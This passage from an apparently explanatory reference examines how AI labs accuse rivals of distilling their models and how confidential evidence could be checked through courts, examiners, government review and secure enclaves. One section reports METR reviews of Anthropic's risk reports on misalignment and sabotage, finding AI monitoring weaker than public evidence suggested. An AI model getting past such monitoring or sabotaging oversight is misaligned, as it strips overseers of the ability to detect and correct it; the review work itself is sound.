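Authors alleged that Anthropic had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries, and in September 2025 it settled their lawsuit for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Fortune (2026)). The case is a reason not to rely on any developer's unsupported account of how it or other companies get their training data, though it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek distilled Claude.

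Secrecy also makes an accusation hard for an innocent company to answer. If Anthropic gave Moonshot the times of 200 requests that it says Moonshot forwarded to Claude, Moonshot could look for those requests in its own logs. It might find that Kimi had answered them, or that they had never reached Moonshot. Without the times, Moonshot can only deny the accusation, which a guilty company would also do.

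Mistakes in secret evidence are also less likely to be caught. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists teacher models that were released after their supposed students. Anyone can spot this error because the agencies named the models. Readers could not have spotted it if the agencies had written only "several American models".

In February Anthropic said it was making its evidence available to "everyone with a stake in the outcome" and sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more at stake than most of those recipients, and Anthropic did not say it had given them anything to check. The published totals and general descriptions gave the three companies little to search for in their own records, and the one sample prompt was an approximation.

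### What the accused could open

Accusers can fairly reply that the accused companies have the best evidence about how their models were trained and could publish some of it. When TechInformed reported on the February accusations, none of the three laboratories had responded publicly or answered media requests. In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce complained that Washington had offered no evidence against Moonshot. The complaint would have been more persuasive if Moonshot had published a list of K3's teacher models at the same time.

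But proving innocence is much harder than providing one example of guilt. To show that no Claude text went into K3, Moonshot might have to open its entire training set, and its competitors would be the most interested in reading it. Anthropic could support its accusation with a few dozen well-chosen records. So it makes sense for the accuser to disclose something specific first, and for the accused to respond to that.

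A company's silence is also stronger evidence of guilt when the question is specific. Suppose 70% of innocent companies and 90% of guilty ones would ignore a vague public accusation. If the probability of guilt was 50% beforehand, silence would raise it to only 56%. If the accuser instead asked about particular accounts and offered to keep the answer confidential, perhaps only 20% of innocent companies would stay silent, compared with 80% of guilty ones. Silence would then raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

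### Other companies' customers in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's September report disclosed much more than its February statement, but some of the new evidence was other people's private business. To support its claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic described what several of those customers had sent:

| Customer, as described by Anthropic | Model they thought they were using | What they sent |
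|---|---|---|
| A user probably affiliated with China's military | Kimi | Surveillance data on one person, from a camera network in Chengdu |
| An engineer at a large state-owned company | Kimi | Internal code and working passwords or keys from several companies |
| An employee of a Chinese technology company | DeepSeek | Specifications and goals of a flagship AI programme |
| An IT operator handling Russian defence data | DeepSeek | Working login details for a government database |
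| Engineers building a Chinese police system | DeepSeek | A tool for comparing people's movements with police records |

If Anthropic's descriptions are accurate, these requests reached Claude, but the descriptions don't show whether Moonshot and DeepSeek sent them there or a routing service did. Records of how the requests travelled would be much better evidence, and Anthropic could publish some of them without mentioning cameras or police.

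The customers could confirm which service they used, but a military surveillance analyst is unlikely to tell reporters, and an engineer who pasted employers' passwords into a chatbot has good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic probably chose these cases because they were striking and supported its warnings about national security. It also said that many forwarded requests came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and that the traffic contained names and email addresses. A few ordinary programmers who used those services would, with their permission, have made better witnesses, but Anthropic did not say that it had contacted any.

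The examples also show how much Anthropic can learn from what people type. In a chapter on biological research, it wrote that AI providers gain "visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It had identified about 35 research projects by reviewing 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. This access makes Anthropic's claims about its users more credible, because its investigators can examine content as well as account details. The same access should worry anyone whose requests might reach Claude through another company.

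#### Who owes those customers what

Anthropic wrote that the forwarding was "likely inconsistent with privacy laws" but did not name the laws. China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to tell people before it sends their personal data abroad, and often to get their separate consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell users who will receive their data and to have a legal basis for sharing it. If Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded personal data in secret, they probably broke whichever of these laws applied.

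Anthropic may have duties too, although it never asked for the data. The GDPR recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but companies may use only the data they need and keep it only as long as they need it. A company that gets personal data from a third party must also usually tell the people concerned, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Moonshot's customers may never have agreed to Anthropic's privacy terms, and they can't ask Anthropic to delete records they don't know it has.

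The working passwords are a more urgent problem, because their owners need to change them. Anthropic did not say whether it had warned the owners. It said it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but did not say whether that intelligence included any customers' data.

Leaving out the customers' names doesn't fully protect them. Few people can have asked Kimi to analyse footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, so Moonshot could probably find the user in its own logs. That would help Moonshot check the accusation, but it could also help the authorities find someone who had leaked military data.

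The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the alleged forwarding. The regulator is better placed than Anthropic to obtain both companies' routing records. If it confirmed the forwarding, its finding would be strong evidence, because it has no obvious wish to help an American accuser. But it could confirm the forwarding without examining whether either company trained a model on Claude's answers.

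## Letting outsiders check evidence that stays confidential

China's internet regulator can read DeepSeek's routing records without publishing them. Similarly, when two companies refuse to show each other their files, a court or auditor can read the evidence and report only part of what it contains.

| Procedure | Who sees the evidence | Who usually pays | Main way it can fail | Can it work between the US and China? |
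|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order | The other side's lawyers and experts | Each side pays its own costs | The owner leaves records out | Only if both companies take part in a lawsuit |
| Court-appointed expert or special master | The appointee, and often the lawyers | The companies, in shares the judge sets | The appointee never learns what to ask for | Only if both companies take part in a lawsuit |
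| Examiner chosen by both sides | The examiner | The companies, usually equally | One side refuses or stops cooperating | Yes, if both governments allow it |
| Government review | Officials | Taxpayers or the reviewed company | The government has already taken a side | Probably only through a third country |
| Sharing among developers | Other members of the group | The members | Members repeat one another's mistakes | No, because the accused are not members |
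| Sealed computing environment | Only an agreed program | The companies | One side supplies false data | Yes, if both trust the hardware |

### Lawyers, experts and 20 million ChatGPT logs

A protective order limits who may see evidence in a lawsuit and what they may do with it. Its strictest level, "attorneys' eyes only", usually lets outside lawyers and approved experts read a file but keeps it from the client's own engineers and executives. In a case involving Uber, the *Protective Order* of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applies this level to computer code and plans for future products. Under a similar order, an expert working for Moonshot could examine Anthropic's logs, and an expert working for Anthropic could search Kimi K3's training data.

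The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI is the best precedent for sharing the logs. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT conversations to see how the model had used their articles. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI had tens of billions of logs. In July 2025 the publishers asked a judge for 120 million of them. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other private details removed, and the publishers accepted.

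In October OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that even conversations without copied articles could matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. She thought the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the existing protective order protected users well enough.

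OpenAI (2025) objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. He found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. That standard defers to the judge who issued the orders, so another judge could reasonably strike a different balance in a distillation case.

The dispute over searching would probably come up again, because Moonshot's experts would need the unflagged traffic as well as the requests that Anthropic's own detection rule had flagged. Without it, they could not find out what the rule had missed or how many honest customers it would also have flagged.

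A random sample alone would not be enough, however, because it could contain too little of a small campaign. If a developer with 20 billion logs produces 20 million, or one in a thousand, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would leave about 16,000 in the sample, which is plenty. The 16,000 requests OpenAI counted in July would leave only about 16. Experts in a distillation case should get every exchange from the suspected accounts, plus a random sample of other customers' traffic for comparison. They should also check which customers the sample covers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's sample left out API customers, and the API is one of the main routes for distillation.

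The other side must also trust the owner to be honest about what records it has. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for penalties against OpenAI, and a lawyer for several of the newspapers said the company had spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search its datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI did not immediately comment. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

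If Anthropic sued Moonshot, its experts would see the training data only if Moonshot took part in the case and Beijing approved the release.

### Three outside examiners in Waymo v. Uber

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Waymo engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken about 14,000 confidential files before founding a company that Uber bought. According to Fortune's (2018) summary, Uber argued that Levandowski may well have taken files but that Uber never used Waymo's technology. An accused AI laboratory could similarly admit to collecting a rival's outputs but deny training on them.

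Uber arranged an outside check before it bought Levandowski's company. Its agreement with the founders described the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg as "an independent third party digital forensic expert", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*. Levandowski told Stroz that he had found five discs of Google data at home and had them shredded. Stroz could not fully confirm this with the shredding company, according to the legal-software company Relativity.

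Waymo had no say in choosing Stroz and no right to its report. When a magistrate judge ordered Uber to hand the report over in June 2017, Levandowski asked an appeals court to block the order, and Waymo had to wait until September for the report. Both companies then sought to restrict access to it. Alsup (2017) refused in *Order Denying Motions for Protective Order over Due Diligence Report*, because public access to the report was "crucial to the public's ability to understand the merits". After the report became public, Waymo and Uber drew different conclusions from it. An examiner's contract should therefore specify who receives the report and which exact questions it must answer.

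The judge also appointed a special master, an outsider who handles part of a case for the court. He chose John Cooper, a San Francisco litigator (The Recorder, 2017, *Meet the Lawyer Playing Traffic Cop*). In December 2017, Cooper found that Uber should have produced a 37-page letter in which a former employee's lawyer alleged corporate espionage and destruction of evidence (Bayles, 2017, *Special Master Says Uber Should Have Produced Letter*). The court had learned about the letter from federal prosecutors, not from Uber. The judge had asked both companies to promise not to challenge Cooper's findings, but both refused (Kennedy, 2017, *Waymo, Uber Won't Agree to Back Special Master's Findings*).

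Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Fortune mentioned speculation that Alphabet had won a right to audit Uber. In November 2019 Uber told investors that an independent software expert had made adverse findings about parts of its self-driving software, and that it might need to redesign them or pay Waymo for a licence. The public learned of the findings and their possible consequences without seeing the code.

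An expert could read Kimi K3's training records and report on them in the same way. But Uber accepted the software expert only to end a lawsuit it might have lost, and Moonshot faces no comparable pressure.

A judge can also appoint an expert witness before trial. The judge in the Waymo case had appointed an economist to estimate damages in Oracle's copyright suit against Google. Such an expert is independent of both sides, but that independence may lead jurors to give the expert's mistakes too much weight.

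### An examiner chosen without a lawsuit

Two companies can jointly hire an examiner by contract. Each could propose five candidates, reject any the other proposes, and pay half the fee into a separate account before the work starts. The contract should specify which records the examiner may see and let the examiner report any refusal to provide them. The companies could also agree to arbitration. China and the United States have joined the New York Convention, under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards.

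Arbitrators set up a similar arrangement in the 1980s, after IBM accused Fujitsu of copying its operating-system software. They let Fujitsu's engineers study IBM's code in a secured facility and take out only the kinds of information that the rules allowed.

The examiner could read Anthropic's logs in San Francisco and Moonshot's training records in Beijing, and leave with only conclusions. Since April 2025, a US rule has restricted giving Chinese companies Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk, even if it is encrypted. Chinese law restricts exports of "important data". Keeping both sets of records where they are would avoid much of the problem, though both governments could still object to the visits.

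### How METR reported on evidence it could not publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from Anthropic's models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

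Readers learned which conclusion the examples supported without seeing them. An examiner of Anthropic's February accusations could likewise report whether the metadata matches for Moonshot's staff are stronger or weaker than Anthropic's description implies.

The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR could assess the reasoning but had little chance of finding evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could also have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. With a veto, a company could suppress an unfavourable review without the public knowing it existed. The simplest protection is to announce each review before it starts.

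METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though it could refuse individual requests. Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private estimate was just below two and the private report added that exceeding two was plausible. METR said that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

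METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR also had the right to reveal whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. An examiner in a distillation dispute should insist on the same right. Comparing the public and private versions of the allegation would also help, as METR did with Anthropic's drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

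The main objection to METR is that it may not be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Even if those ties don't bias METR's work, Moonshot would have good reason to reject METR as a neutral examiner of Anthropic's claims.

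### Review by a government body

Government officials can examine classified evidence that no private examiner would get. But the US government has publicly accused Moonshot, and the Chinese government has publicly defended Chinese laboratories, so neither government is neutral.

From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance examined the source code of its telecoms equipment. A board led by a senior British security official oversaw the work and published annual reports. In 2018 the board said that it could give only limited assurance about the security risks, partly because staff had trouble confirming that the code they had read was the code running in the equipment. An examiner of K3's training records would face the same difficulty, and should check the records against the released weights.

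In 2020 Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks anyway, after new American export restrictions. A Chinese laboratory might conclude from this that opening its records would not protect it. An offer of review would be more attractive if the American government promised in advance to drop a particular threat if the reviewer found no distillation.

### What the Frontier Model Forum members share

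OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Forum, lists Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as the other three members. xAI, which makes the Grok 4 model that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, is not a member.

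This sharing can stop a campaign quickly, but it is a poor check on attribution because members may adopt one another's conclusions. The Forum could reduce this risk by having each member record its own conclusion before reading anyone else's. Members could publish cryptographic commitments to those conclusions to prove they had not changed them later.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies have tried sharing evidence about risk privately and found it very difficult. Competitors face legal and social obstacles. Detection details are probably easier to share than safety research because the companies all want to block the same accounts, but uncertainty about antitrust law has still limited how much they share.

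### Running a test that nobody can watch

A sealed computing environment can compare two secret datasets without showing either company the other's data. It could work as follows:

1. Both companies read and approve a short test program.
2. A protected part of a chip, called a secure enclave, loads the program and signs its fingerprint, so that each company can confirm that nobody has changed it.
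3. Each company sends encrypted data that only this program can read.
4. The program releases the agreed result and deletes the data.

Anthropic might supply 100,000 exchanges from accounts that it attributes to Moonshot and another 100,000 from unrelated customers. The program would search K3's fine-tuning data for passages of at least 50 words that match Claude's replies, and release only the number of exchanges with matches in each group. If it found 4,000 in the first group and 15 in the second, that would be strong evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's replies. Finding no matches would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since Moonshot could have rewritten the text.

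Moonshot could supply a false dataset, so the program should check the data against a commitment Moonshot made before the dispute. The companies must also limit the number of tests, since twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility out of about a million.

The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost under $1,000, but they needed physical access to the server, so neither party to the dispute should host the machine. A neutral host in Singapore or Switzerland might satisfy both, although Moonshot could still distrust American-designed chips. A cryptographic method called private set intersection can count exact matches on ordinary computers, but it can't run more complicated tests.

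### A minimum disclosure for public allegations

Each of these procedures takes time, and most need the accused company's cooperation. An accuser can publish a short, standard statement quickly and without that cooperation. The minimum disclosure below is this reference's own synthesis, and no law or industry body has adopted it.

1. Claims: which of the five claims the accuser is making (collection, attribution, authorisation, training and effect), about which versions of which models.
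2. Period: the first and last dates of the alleged conduct.
3. Counting rule: what the accuser counts as an exchange, and how it treats retries and shared accounts.
4. Evidence and confidence: the type of evidence for each claim, with a probability.
5. Alternatives: the innocent explanations that investigators considered, and any they could not rule out.
6. Withheld material: what the accuser is keeping back, why, and which claims depend on it.
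7. Checks: which outsiders saw the evidence, who paid them, and whether they reached their own conclusions.
8. Reply: what the accuser asked the accused company, how long it allowed for an answer, and what the company said.
9. Corrections: where and how quickly the accuser will correct mistakes.

Stating only "high confidence" would not satisfy the fourth item. The sixth item would let an accuser keep a detection signal secret, but not the fact that its whole attribution depends on that signal.

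### An invented case

Suppose Alder, an American developer, accuses Brook, a Chinese one. Brook released its model Brook 2 on 12 May. Alder publishes the following on 18 June:

| Item | Alder's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claims | Brook collected Alder 3's outputs despite a regional ban and trained Brook 2 on them. Alder makes no claim about effect |
| Period | 1 March to 30 April |
| Counting rule | 5.2 million exchanges that contain one fixed instruction, without retries. The same 2,400 accounts carried another 4.4 million exchanges, which Alder does not attribute to Brook |
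| Alternatives | Evaluation is unlikely, because 94% of 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges asked for full worked solutions. Alder can't rule out other customers of the same reseller |
| Withheld material | Account and staff names, for privacy, and the wording of the instruction, which still helps detection. The attribution depends on both |
| Checks | A cloud company confirmed the daily totals from its own logs, without payment. Nobody outside Alder has checked the attribution |
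| Reply | Alder sent Brook specific questions on 1 June and allowed 14 days. Brook did not answer |
| Corrections | On the same page within seven days, with the old text still visible |

The next table gives the evidence for each claim and Brook's reply, which arrives a week after publication. Alder estimates each probability assuming that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Alder's evidence | Probability | Brook's reply |
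|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Request logs and the cloud company's totals | 99% | Accepts that someone collected the outputs |
| Attribution | Confirmed work email addresses of 11 Brook staff, and a numbered task list that runs across the accounts | 85% | Accepts 2 million exchanges. Says the reseller adds the fixed instruction to every customer's requests |
| Authorisation | The regional ban | 95% | Accepts the breach |
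| Training | 340 requests for help with a script that fed Alder 3's replies into a job called "B2" | 70% | Says B2 was an unreleased research model, not Brook 2 |
| Effect | None | No claim | No reply needed |

Multiplying the first three probabilities gives about 80% for unauthorised collection by Brook. Multiplying by the probability of training as well lowers the figure to about 56%. A fair headline would say that Alder has good evidence of unauthorised access and thinks it slightly more likely than not that Brook trained Brook 2 on the outputs.

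Brook's reply should follow the same format. In it, Brook says that 14 staff sent its 2 million exchanges between 1 March and 30 April, a count based on the reseller's invoices. Brook withholds the staff's names and the rest of its training recipe. Nobody has checked this account yet, but Brook published a commitment to Brook 2's fine-tuning data on 10 May, two days before the model's release. It offers to let an examiner inspect that data and its saved checkpoints, and promises to correct any mistakes within seven days.

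The companies agree on an examiner, who buys an account from the reseller and confirms that the reseller adds the instruction to everyone's requests. The examiner then tests Brook 2's checkpoints for signs of training on the logged exchanges and finds none. If the test detects 90% of models trained on such exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of others, the negative result lowers the probability of such training from 70% to about 20%.

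Alder should now cut its count from 5.2 million to 2 million and withdraw the training claim. Its claim of unauthorised access stands, because Brook admitted the access. Brook was able to find the mistake in the larger count only because it had the counting rule.

Brook also gains from answering. If it had stayed silent, the probability of training would have risen from 70% to about 90%, given the response rates assumed earlier for specific questions.

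### Other proposals, and accusers who would ignore this one

Cotra would ask for more than this minimum. She wants outside investigators of AI risk to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators. That goal is more suitable when the evidence is mostly test results than when much of it is customers' conversations.

An accuser could complete all nine items above and still fall short of Eichensehr's cross-checking standard for cyberattacks, as Alder's attribution does until the examiner arrives. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, suggested in 2017 that an international consortium of independent experts, with no government members, should attribute major cyberattacks. Such a consortium would be more credible than Alder, but it would need funding, and companies would have to trust it with their logs.

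The strongest objection to a voluntary standard is that it binds only accusers who choose to follow it, and those with weak evidence have the most reason not to. It may even put candid accusers at a disadvantage, since Alder's 56% looks weak beside a competitor's undefined "high confidence".

The people who act on allegations could change that. The Commerce Department could ask for the nine items before considering a company for the Entity List, and the Frontier Model Forum could require them before members circulate a company's name. Congress could add the items to the distillation bill's provisions for a public list of attackers. These steps would not bind the White House when it makes its own accusations, or force a company like Brook to reply. But before officials repeat a claim of "high confidence", they can at least ask the accuser for a probability and a counting rule.
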